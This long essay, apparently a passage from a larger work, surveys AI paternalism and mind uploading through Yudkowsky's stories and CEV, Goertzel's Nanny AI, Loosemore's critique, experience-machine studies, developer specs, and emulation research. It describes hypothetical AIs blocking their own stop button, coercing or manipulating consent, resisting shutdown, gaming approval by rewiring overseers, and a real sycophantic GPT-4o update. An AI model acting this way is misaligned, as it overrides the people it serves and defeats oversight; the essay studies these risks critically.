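An emergency stop can fail if the machine prevents people from using it instead of giving them no reason to use it. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary wish-granting machine, the Outcome Pump, that has a button for users who regret their wish. The machine treats any future in which someone presses the button as extremely bad. When a user who regrets his wish reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him before he can press it.

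### "Failed Utopia #4-2"

In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), a more careful maker wants people to be happy and gives his AI 107 precautions. It must never want to lie, arrange people's lives from outside, or tamper with their minds.

A married man named Stephen wakes up on Mars. The AI has made him young again, ended lethal violence, and provided a mild climate with plenty of food. It has also concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible unless it alters their minds, which it doesn't want to do. So it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created an ideal companion for each person. It predicts that humanity will be considerably happier within about a week.

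Stephen objects that he doesn't want this. The AI answers that it can predict all his arguments and knows how people would have wanted it programmed, but that its maker didn't program it to care. Under one of its precautions, it must die once 90% of humanity wants it dead. The figure is 89.8% when Stephen asks, and soon afterwards the AI disappears, leaving everything it has done in place.

The AI is banned from altering minds, but it still coerces people by changing their surroundings. The stop rule works as its author intended, but it takes effect too late and doesn't undo what the AI has done. The AI's forecast of Stephen's happiness may also be correct, so he can't defend himself by proving it wrong. Some readers liked the arrangement, and Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it.

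The companions make the outcome even harder to judge. Stephen's companion is a conscious person, five minutes old, whom the AI designed to suit him even though he doesn't want her there. She says she would never have done this to anyone. The AI counts her as part of the solution, and nothing in the story indicates that it considered her interests separately.

The story is a worked example of how a long list of sensible rules can still permit something almost everyone rejects, though it isn't evidence that an AI would behave like this.

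### Coherent extrapolated volition

If the trouble comes from the maker's own list of values, one answer is to have the AI work out what people want. In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposed a method for this called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). It starts from the difference between a decision and a volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

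An AI using CEV would make a detailed model of each living person and predict what that person would want under four conditions:

- They knew more.
- They thought faster, which includes thinking better.
- They were more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wants to become someone who doesn't hate, the killing isn't part of his volition.
- They had "grown up farther together", so that the model includes how people influence one another.

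The AI would then look for strong agreement among these predicted wishes and act on it. Yudkowsky wrote that a prediction is weakened by *spread*, which is uncertainty about what the person would want, *muddle*, which is self-contradiction, and *distance*, which is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. All three should count more heavily against making something happen than against preventing it. An 80% chance that our distant descendants will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, isn't a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, he wrote, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the predictions are too chaotic, the AI should stop safely and do nothing.

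CEV is meant only as a starting point. Its first task is to work out what people would want in its place, which might be another AI, a constitution, or nothing. Yudkowsky hoped that any lasting arrangement would set a few simple background rules and leave people to run their own lives.

He also wanted to stop a small group from taking over, so the programmers get no larger say than anyone else. To show why they should accept this, he imagined terrorists building a superintelligence and asked what advice he would want them to follow. He would want them to consult all of humanity, and he concluded that he should too.

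Still, CEV overrides people by design. Their present decisions carry some weight, but a prediction that they would later be horrified can outweigh those decisions. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, the AI would decide what people meant, as it does with Fred's choice of box.

Yudkowsky saw the danger in people overriding others for their own good. In his view, a helpful friend shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because people predict badly and like to interfere in other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But Yudkowsky thought an AI needs different precautions, because it seemed to him little better than murder to carry out a fatal wish after Fred has ignored a warning.

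### What a majority could impose

Under CEV, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might win over a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Such rules could protect minorities, but later in the same essay Yudkowsky worried that they would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He wrote that a side that won strongly enough might need to rewrite the whole process. If it did, a minority could lose its protection in the first round.

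Yudkowsky discussed a case in which only 20% of people turn out to be kind, or to care about being kind, after extrapolation. The other 80% are selfish. They wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might vote to let anyone with a computer do anything with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. They might also exclude the 20% from future decisions or make them grow up selfish. He called this "a real possibility".

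The torture rule would be an unusual kind of harmful success. The AI would do what most people want on reflection, and the voters would live well. The victims would be minds that had no vote because they didn't exist when the AI consulted everyone. Even if the procedure worked as designed, the result could be worse than extinction if there were enough victims.

One remedy is a bill of rights that no majority can override. Yudkowsky expected humanity's volition to adopt one, but refused to write it himself because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong, and his mistakes might be permanent. Another remedy is to give each person's volition control over that person's own life. He rejected this as a starting point because the programmers would have to set permanent rules for how individuals may affect one another. A collective process could later choose individual control,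 but he thought the reverse change was impossible. He also pointed out that an infant's present mind may contain no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that followed only the infant's volition might turn it into something else.

His last safeguard is an off switch. The programmers may refuse to launch, or appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted future and answers only yes or no. If the answer is no, they might try another method, but with a limit of about three attempts so that they can't keep searching for a future that suits them.

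The judge's job is hard because even a good future may be shocking. Yudkowsky thought that any good future would contain something horrifying to people today, just as interracial marriage would have horrified many Americans in 1800. He even included the possibility that everyone would be uploaded whether they liked it or not. A judge who rejected anything shocking would block moral progress, but one who tolerated shocks might approve an atrocity that came with a sophisticated justification.

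Other objections concern the idea itself. People's wishes might not converge even with unlimited knowledge, in which case CEV would do little or nothing. The programmers' choice of how to extrapolate those wishes could also affect the outcome. Yudkowsky accepted both points.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin raised a deeper objection in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, where he attacked rulers who claim to act for their subjects' "real" selves. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. The diamond case is persuasive because Fred will agree as soon as he opens the boxes. He may never agree with a conclusion that takes a thousand years of growth to reach, and an AI that acts on it today does so without his consent. Yudkowsky partly met this objection by requiring more certainty for distant conclusions,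 and he denied that CEV would have any moral authority. People would be free to disagree with CEV, but they would still have to live with what it did.

The plan has become more cautious over time. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident they can align a very advanced AI on complicated targets.

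### Goertzel's Nanny AI

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought CEV needed breakthroughs nobody knew how to make. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed building something he considered easier, an AI guardian that keeps order while people work out how to have a good singularity. Advanced technology lets small groups do more and more damage, and he thought governments were too slow to stop them.

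The guardian would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which Goertzel regarded as only a modest lead. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its goals would include ending disease, scarcity and involuntary death. It would also have to:

- prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- avoid rapid increases in its own intelligence and changes to its goals
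- avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals
- hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel, a self-described rebel who hates bosses, disliked the idea. He compared the guardian to government, which he also considered unpleasant but necessary. He conceded that setting up the guardian would need either close cooperation between powerful governments or one party acting without everyone else's permission. The second option would begin with the kind of seizure of power that Davidson warns about.

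Goertzel's safeguards have gaps. If 30% of people objected to a policy and everyone else approved, the majority rule wouldn't protect them. The ban on threatening technologies would cover almost anything that could switch the guardian off. The mandate to help end involuntary death would give the guardian a reason to restrict mountaineering, fast cars and perhaps unhealthy food, because the deaths they cause are usually involuntary. Goertzel's list of goals doesn't include freedom. The majority rule might prevent the most unpopular restrictions at first, but people who grow up under close protection may come to approve of it.

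In Jack Williamson's science-fiction story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots protect people from every danger until there is almost nothing left that people may do. Yudkowsky used the story as an example of a future that is lost even though everyone in it is safe.

Goertzel relied on the time limit to prevent this. But the AI nanny would have to recognise a suitable successor and give up power on schedule, and a mistake in its goals could affect both steps. He replied that an AI has no natural tendency to become greedy or to rewrite its goals, and that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology. This reply addresses an AI that turns selfish, but not one that sincerely concludes that giving up power would endanger people. He admitted that the AI might misinterpret even the instruction to be open-minded about misinterpretation, but defended the plan as better than the alternatives.

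His later paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a guardian that prevents the singularity permanently. The argument that made the nanny comparison attractive doesn't apply to permanent supervision.

A guardian is also unlikely to be easier to build safely than a friendly superintelligence. According to the reference page *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that it would require solving most or all of the problems of building one. The guardian would have to understand what counts as harm and keep its goals stable while it controls the world. Its limited intelligence may make its mistakes less extreme, but people still couldn't overpower it.

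Even so, some people would accept a bad guardian. In *the maker of mind*, a discussion of a story about an AI-managed world, one reader grants that human potential there is permanently crippled but calls it "still better than dying". This view is natural if the alternative is extinction, but the same world looks much worse when compared with a null failure.

### Would a clever enough machine know better?

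Loosemore thinks many of these scenarios are incoherent. He argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to understand people extremely well, so it would know that nobody who asked for happiness meant a drip of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in reward. We would question the sanity of a person who proposed putting everyone in bottles to make them happy, and Loosemore sees no reason to call a machine superintelligent for proposing the same thing.

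His argument goes as follows:

1. A superintelligence knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are imprecise, its information is incomplete, and its designers make mistakes.
2. Its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is an example of such a mistake.
3. It can carry on only if it treats its own conclusion as beyond question, which contradicts what it knows about itself.
4. A system that noticed this contradiction would probably redesign itself to take more context into account.

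Loosemore blames the assumption that an AI will reason from explicit statements towards a single explicit goal. He prefers designs in which a huge number of weak constraints influence one another, as he believes they do in human brains, so that no single badly written line can control everything. He points out that about seven billion intelligences of this kind already existed, while nobody had built a general intelligence of the other kind. In *Review of SuperIntelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis also disputes that ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem for AI research.

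The usual reply, which Bostrom made in 2014, is that an AI can understand what its programmers meant without having the goal of doing it. The AI may well know that they didn't mean for it to use electrodes, but its goal is to make people happy. Its reasoning about the world can be flawless, and learning that the programmers object still gives it no new reason to change that goal. Similarly, someone who learns that evolution "designed" sexual desire to produce children doesn't conclude that contraception is a mistake.

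This reply defeats step 3 for an AI whose goal really is fixed separately from its knowledge. Such an AI only has to want something other than what its makers wanted, and it needn't think it is infallible.

Loosemore has a stronger argument about AIs that have to check with people. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI whose goal is to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI that must consult the programmers before acting would rewire them first. The objection is a good one if the AI follows a rule to ask permission, but it doesn't apply if the AI's goal is to obtain approval, because the AI can meet that goal by changing the people who give it. Much of the risk therefore depends on which of these training produces.

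Language models have changed the argument. A model learns the concept of happiness from human writing rather than from a definition in code, and developers then train it to behave well partly by drawing on what it has already learned. Its goals and concepts develop in the same network, so it may not fit the picture of a brilliant mind attached to a crude, separate goal. Critics of the older arguments also say that language models acquired common sense more easily than those arguments led people to expect. Defenders answer that they always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them.

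The evidence so far is mixed. Language models usually interpret requests sensibly, which supports Loosemore. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed. Training had made the model more likely to flatter, even though it could still distinguish flattery from good advice. The experiments on emergent misalignment show a similar effect. After a little extra training, models used what they had learned about people to give harmful answers.

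*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers a different reason for hope. It argues that a slightly wrong idea of the good is dangerous mainly in an AI that pursues that idea over the long term as hard as it can. An AI that follows instructions in safe ways can have quite strange motives and still do little damage. This would help with the happiness maximiser, but only if people don't instruct such an AI to look after humanity indefinitely.

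Loosemore's objection also doesn't apply to every kind of paternalism. It works best against the dopamine drip, where people's protests are evidence that the AI has misunderstood them. But an AI that uses CEV expects protests from people who haven't yet grown wise enough to agree, and a guardian expects them from people who want to build dangerous machines. Either AI could understand the protests perfectly and see them as the reason it is needed.

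### Is a content but unfree population badly off?

So far this has assumed that being overridden is bad for people. If they end up happy, it may not be.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, people kept happy by electrodes in their brains have extremely good lives. If quality means contentment, a long, mild captivity also scores higher on the life-year scale than 40 years of freedom.

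Desire theorists think that a life goes well when people get what they want. On this view, Stephen is badly off on Mars, at least at first, because he wants to be with his wife. But an AI could satisfy the theory by changing his desires. To avoid that result, desire theorists can count only the desires that people would have without such interference, or with full information. The full-information version raises the same question as CEV, which is how much Stephen would still mind if he were better informed.

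Other philosophers believe that freedom, knowledge and real relationships are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. The contented captives lack some of these, so their lives are worse than they feel. Autonomy can also matter as a claim on how others treat us. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that a person's own good is never sufficient reason to coerce him. One of his arguments was that people usually know their own interests better than anyone else does. That argument would not apply to a superintelligence, which would know their interests better than they do. But Mill also thought that a person's own way of living is best partly because it is his own, and that would still be true even if a superintelligence could better predict how his choices would turn out.

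The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described a machine that would give you any experiences you like while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the experiences.

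Most people do refuse. In a 2014 study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84% of participants declined. But their answers may partly reflect a preference for the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by telling students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and asking whether they would return to reality.

| What participants learned about their real life | Share who would stay in the machine |
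|---|---|
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| It is unlike the life they know, with no further details | 46% |
| They are rich artists living in Monaco | 50% |

If people valued contact with reality above everything else, nearly all of them should have left. Weijers also designed a version in which participants choose for a stranger who has already spent time both in and out of the machine. Their answers split almost evenly, and he concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories that measure welfare by experience alone. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% would enter the machine but 53% would take a pill with a similar effect, so some of the resistance seems to be to the tanks and electrodes.

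These were small studies, mostly of students, about a choice nobody has ever faced. They weaken Nozick's argument without refuting it, since a substantial share of participants preferred reality even when it meant giving up a familiar life. They also don't directly test how much people value freedom, because people can refuse the illusions of Nozick's machine, whereas Stephen's life on Mars is real and nobody asked him whether he wanted it.

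De Brigard's result suggests that an AI couldn't justify overriding people by asking them afterwards whether they approve. If many people choose to stay in whatever life they already have, a survey taken after a few decades of benevolent captivity might show that most of the captives approve, even if most of them would have refused at the start.

In this scenario, the case for the modest claim is fairly strong for anyone who gives freedom much weight, but weak for a hedonist. If people are contented, none of these views gives the strong claim much support. That claim depends on someone suffering, such as the minds that Yudkowsky's selfish majority would allow people to torture.

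### What developers tell their models

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these already take a position on paternalism.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, tells models to help people on their own terms and not to steer them towards an agenda. The September 2025 version added that a model must not adopt extra goals, such as enforcing the law or morality, as ends in themselves. It also stated that humanity should stay in control of how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped. These rules forbid a model to decide by itself to improve people's lives against their will. OpenAI made an exception for teenagers in December 2025, when it added principles that put their safety first, even where this conflicts with other goals such as freedom to explore ideas.

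Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should care about people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. The constitution treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Claude may discourage people from depending on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Considering what someone would endorse on reflection is a small, everyday version of extrapolated volition, although Claude is supposed to act on it through honest conversation and not by force.

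For larger interventions, the constitution also forbids Claude to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, and says that Claude should give human oversight priority over its own ethical judgement during the current period. An AI that followed the second rule wouldn't move anyone to Mars, even if it was sure of the benefits.

The documents state what the companies want, but the GPT-4o update shows that training can fail to produce it. The documents also deal mostly with one person asking for help with one decision. A system that allocates medical care or manages a city's traffic has to restrict some people for the sake of others, and can't ask each of them every time. The rules against manipulation will also become harder to interpret as models improve. If a model can predict which honest description would lead a person to choose each option, any description it gives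 will influence the choice.

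## Mind uploading that works and still harms

An uploading project could achieve everything its engineers set out to do and still leave people worse off than if it had failed. An emulation is a program, so whoever controls the computer can copy the person, pause them, edit them, or keep them running for a thousand years. A dictator or an overprotective AI ruling over people with bodies is more limited, because a body is in one place, lives at one speed, and eventually dies.

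### From a brain to a program

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the usual plan in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). In outline, it has four steps:

1. Technicians preserve the brain, for instance with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
2. They cut it into extremely thin slices and scan each one with a microscope, which destroys the brain.
3. Software reconstructs the neurons and their connections from the images and turns them into a model.
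4. A computer runs the model and links it to a simulated or robotic body, so that it can sense and act.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) gives a short argument that mind uploading should work in principle. Every organ, including the brain, seems to be a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws. Engineers can in principle simulate any such system as closely as they like. Some philosophers and physicists deny that the brain is this kind of machine, or that a computer could imitate it.

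People could upload a mind without understanding how the brain thinks if they copied its parts in enough detail, but nobody knows how much detail is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. The experts at their workshop mostly guessed that a model of individual cells, perhaps with some of their chemistry, would be enough.

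Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put more weight on recording the living brain at work, a stage that comes before all four steps. A map of the wiring doesn't show how strongly one cell drives another, and recordings can supply some of what is missing. They expect recording a mammal's whole brain cell by cell to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would then have to borrow much of this information from other brains, so the copy of a particular person might be partly generic.

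They also distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

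### What researchers have reproduced so far

Nobody has yet emulated a whole animal by this standard. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem. They rated the existing models of five species, and none scored highly on every measure. The table shows the state of work on each species, with the fly's figures updated to September 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models have reproduced |
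|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Scanned, with checking under way | How one circuit controls eye position, and a reflex response to moving scenery |
| Adult fruit fly | 166,700 with the nerve cord | Complete | Which neurons respond during feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Detailed cortical circuits, with much of the wiring inferred |
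| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Networks of similar size, but no person's behaviour |

The newest fruit fly map is the first to cover an adult's whole central nervous system, both brain and nerve cord. It comes from a male and, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, contains 124 million connections. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the researchers next want to map larval zebrafish and a small related fish.

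In March 2026, six months before the journal *Cell* published that map, the head of the start-up Eon Systems announced that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom itself, and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team connected an existing model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, based on an earlier map, to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sent the brain model data on what the body had touched or tasted, read the activity of a few output neurons, and sent the body commands such as "turn" or "groom". The body's existing controllers turned these commands into movements. The team had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand, and the fly couldn't learn or get hungry.

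*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that a short script would have produced much the same video by having the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Eon's head replied that uploading comes in degrees.

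The underlying brain model is still impressive because it predicts some real responses from little more than the wiring. But Mineault points out that it gives every neuron the same electrical properties (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). A wiring map shows how many connections run between two cells, but not exactly how strong they are or how long a signal takes to cross them.

Size alone doesn't make up for missing data. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It combines data from many animals, so it isn't a copy of any one mouse. A German team has shown that the supercomputer JUPITER can run a network with 20 billion neurons, as many as the human cortex. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human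 Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny, who objects that researchers can simulate something the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain".

The cost of brain mapping is falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a complete map of a mouse brain to take up to 17 years and to cost between $7 billion and $21 billion in human checking alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the people behind the 2025 report, now estimates about five years and $100 million in total. Its author finds it plausible that people alive today will see a human brain running on a computer within a few decades. That is one informed person's guess, and even a complete map of a mouse brain would be far from a working emulation of it.

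### A convincing copy that isn't the person

The 2008 roadmap ranks degrees of success. At one level, an emulation behaves more like one particular brain than like any other. Above that, it can take over the person's place in society, have the same kind of conscious experience, and count as a continuation of the person. Friends and colleagues could check the behaviour, but nobody knows how to check the experience or the continuation, which determine whether the person has survived the upload.

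Chalmers's argument about machine intelligence doesn't depend on consciousness, because a system that acts intelligently will change the world whether or not it feels anything. But a person deciding whether to let technicians slice up their brain for uploading has to consider whether the copy would be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could imitate a mind without having one. Chalmers disagrees. He holds that a system that copies the brain's internal computational structure as well as its behaviour will also have the important parts of its mind.

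His main reason is a thought experiment about gradual uploading. Tiny devices replace a person's neurons one at a time, and each does exactly what the old cell did. If nobody is conscious at the end, consciousness must have either vanished or faded during the process. It might vanish when a single neuron is replaced, which seems arbitrary. Or it might fade, leaving a person with hardly any experience who still insists that everything feels normal. He finds both implausible and concludes that the person stays conscious throughout. Someone who believes that experience depends on living cells can still accept that it fades.

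Even a conscious copy of someone might be a different person. Suppose a scanner leaves the brain unharmed, so the customer walks out of the clinic while an emulation wakes up in a computer. It is natural to describe the emulation as a new person with the customer's memories. If so, it is hard to see how killing the customer would make the emulation the same person as the customer.

Chalmers contrasts this with gradual uploading, in which technicians replace 1% of the brain every month. The person would seem to survive each month, and therefore all hundred. But if the technicians did the same work in an hour, and then in a second, the procedure would begin to look like destructive uploading. Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading and less sure about the destructive kind. Others, following Derek Parfit, think that survival in this strict sense isn't what matters,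 and that a person should be content if someone with their memories and character carries on.

Researchers are working towards a method of uploading that would destroy the customer's brain. Nobody has a device that could replace a living neuron in the way Chalmers imagines.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar treated uploading as a wager on whether uploads would be conscious. If they are, a person who refuses to upload misses some benefits. If they aren't, a person who uploads dies and leaves an unfeeling program behind. Agar thought that by the time anyone could upload, medicine would offer a long and healthy biological life anyway, so a person who refused would lose little. He concluded that uploading would be irrational as long as there was any real chance that Searle was right and uploads wouldn't be conscious.

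Neil Levy replied in 2011 that a rule against anything that might kill you forbids far too much, since crossing a road might kill you. He also thought Agar had overestimated the chance of death. Agar answered that Levy overstated the benefits of a successful upload.

The life-year scale makes it easier to see what they disagree about. Let q be the chance that the customer doesn't survive the procedure, U the good years an emulation would have, and L the good years left without it. These are new sums and neither philosopher's. Uploading is worthwhile if

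(1 − q) × U > L

With U at 1,400, if medicine has improved as much as Agar expects and L is 1,000, the customer should refuse once q passes about 29%. If L is 40, the limit is 97%. Agar's wager is therefore weakest for dying patients, the people most likely to volunteer, because someone with a month to live could accept almost any risk.

Both philosophers treat death as the worst result. Suppose there is also a chance y that the emulation spends its 1,400 years in captivity, at a badness of k per year. For the dying patient, the condition becomes roughly

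q + (1 + k) × y < 1

If q is 30% and k is 10, the patient should refuse when the chance of captivity is above about 6%. Some people already reason this way. One participant in the forum exchange with Wei Dai said the main reason they hadn't signed up to have their body frozen after death was the risk of waking up in a "personal hell-world".

An emulation that is conscious but damaged could be a different kind of disaster from one that feels nothing. Sandberg worried about such emulations in "Ethics of brain emulations" (2014). An early emulation might have something like dementia or severe pain and be unable to tell anyone, and its makers might blame its odd behaviour on a software fault.

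### Pressure, persuasion and force

In "Friendship Is Optimal" (2012), a story by a writer known as Iceman, a games company builds a superintelligence to run an online world based on *My Little Pony* and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values through friendship and ponies. The superintelligence invents destructive uploading because it can satisfy people far more thoroughly inside the game than outside. Its maker has forbidden it to upload anyone who hasn't agreed.

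The AI keeps this rule to the letter. It works out what each person wants to hear and says it at the right moment. As more people leave, jobs, services and friends disappear from the physical world, and staying behind becomes harder. Almost everyone eventually agrees to go. Those who go live very happily as ponies in a world that the AI designs around each of them.

Each person agrees, but the AI has arranged the choice. A negotiator who can predict your reaction to every sentence and controls what happens if you refuse hardly needs force. The story is a thought experiment and gives no evidence that an AI would do this, but it shows that a consent rule can fail without anyone breaking it, because the rule doesn't cover what leads up to the decision.

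Ordinary economic pressure could have a similar effect. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson predicts what would happen if emulations, or "ems", became cheap before other kinds of advanced AI arrived. Companies would copy good workers as often as they liked, so wages would fall to about the cost of running an em. A typical em would think perhaps a thousand times faster than a human. Biological workers could not compete, and people without investments, insurance or charity would have nothing to live on.

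Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, since nobody would hire the thousandth-best accountant if copies of the best one cost the same. Those few would be under great pressure to sell copies of themselves. Everyone else would be out of work whether they uploaded or not, so his scenario doesn't have whole populations uploading to find work.

Many critics of uploading worry that people will be uploaded by force, though almost no one openly defends this. When a critic on one forum accused enthusiasts of wanting to upload everybody, including the unwilling, a commenter called the idea crazy and said that none of the people the critic had linked to held it. Another commenter wanted to keep a human body and make sure everyone else could too. The closest exception in the literature is probably Yudkowsky's remark that a good future might include forced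 uploading, though he did not propose it as a policy.

The lack of defenders of forced uploading is reassuring about today's enthusiasts, but a future ruler could force people to upload without a theory of why it is good. A dictator might do it to interrogate a prisoner, or an AI might do it to save the resources needed to feed human bodies.

Consent is a problem even when nobody applies pressure. The person who signs the form may die during the procedure, and if the emulation is a different person, it wakes up bound by someone else's decision. Any later copies are even further removed from the original consent. An emulation could consent for itself once it was running, but by then it would depend on the computer's owner to keep existing.

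### What an owner can do to an emulation

Nearly every technology that could make an emulation's life better could also make it worse. A backup protects against accidents, but it also lets a kidnapper restore a victim who has died and try again. Editing could remove chronic pain, but it could also remove the emulation's wish to leave. A pause of fifty years might feel like an instant to the emulation, but everyone it knew could be dead when it woke up. An interrogator could run a thousand copies of a prisoner, try a different approach on each, keep the one that worked, and delete the rest.

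Hanson's ems live with milder versions of this. He expects many to be short-lived copies, or "spurs", made to do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower speed. He thinks most ems would accept this, because employers would copy people who did, and would generally find their lives worth living. Selection would certainly favour workers who don't complain, but those workers might still have reason to.

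Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a case in which nobody intends the simulated minds to be people. An AI trying to understand human psychology might run trillions of simulations of human minds, expose them to various situations, and delete them once it had its answer. If the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious, this would be what Bostrom calls "mind crime". A well-intentioned AI following Yudkowsky's plan to predict what each person would want could do this by accident. Observers might not notice, because everything would happen inside the machine.

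A simple example shows how quickly such harms could multiply. A technician starts a stress test on a scanned person at eight on Friday evening and comes back at eight on Monday morning. The test runs n copies at s times human speed for t hours, so the copies live through

n × s × t

hours between them. With 1,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed, the 60 hours of the weekend become 60 million hours, or about 6,800 years. Each copy lives through nearly seven of them. If a year of the test is as bad as ten ordinary years are good, the weekend does as much harm as taking away 68,000 good years, which is the loss from killing about 1,700 people with 40 years left to live.

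The sum assumes that each copy counts separately. Some philosophers hold that exact duplicates having the same experience add nothing to the total, so a thousand identical copies would suffer only seven years in all. Bostrom has argued against that view. In any case, copies that received even slightly different inputs would soon stop being identical.

Hardware also limits n × s, because running one emulation a thousand times faster takes about as much computing power as running a thousand at normal speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain with very simple neurons needs roughly 0.1 petaflops, or a hundred trillion calculations a second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives about 120 petaflops for a human brain. A supercomputer as fast as JUPITER, which runs at about 1,000 petaflops, could run eight such people at normal speed if it had enough memory. The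 weekend in the example would take around 125,000 of these machines, and more if emulation required more complex neurons. Abuse on that scale would be impossible today even with a perfect scan, but a scan can be stored until computers are faster.

The release of a male fly's wiring data shows, on a small scale, how hard it would be to control a scan once it is public. Mineault reports that people on social media connected the wiring to video games and robots, set it to trade cryptocurrency, and made it watch short videos. Some observers worried that somebody was torturing a fly. Mineault answers that these programs aren't conscious and that most of them barely use the wiring. He welcomes the public interest, which seems reasonable. If the data had come from a person and the programs had worked, nobody could have recalled the copies.

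### Uploads first or AI first?

The reader who questioned Dai suggested that an unfriendly AI would probably just wipe out humanity, while a future that began with uploads might be worse, because uploads are people and can suffer. If so, anyone who accepts the strong claim has a reason to prefer that AI comes first.

The suggestion has some merit, because a future led by uploads would contain human minds by definition, but it would also have human rulers. The first person to upload and improve themselves could pull ahead of everyone else, and other uploads would be easier to torture or brainwash than people with bodies. One forum writer concludes for this reason that uploading is more dangerous than AI. The writer argues that humans have never been aligned with one another, which is why locks and police exist, and that an aligned superintelligence should come first because only it could keep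 order among people of wildly different intelligence.

Dai replied that AI projects that aim at human values might also produce something worse than extinction, since bad designs may differ only slightly from good ones, and that some of the proposed projects are closely related to uploading. He also thought that people could judge the question only by intuition, which seemed extremely unreliable here.

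Another reply is that emulations would keep human motives. An emulation of a kind person starts out kind, whereas nobody is sure how to give an AI a conscience. That helps only if kind people are emulated first and their kindness lasts through absolute power and self-modification. Otherwise an emulation could turn out to be sadistic or vengeful, as any human ruler could.

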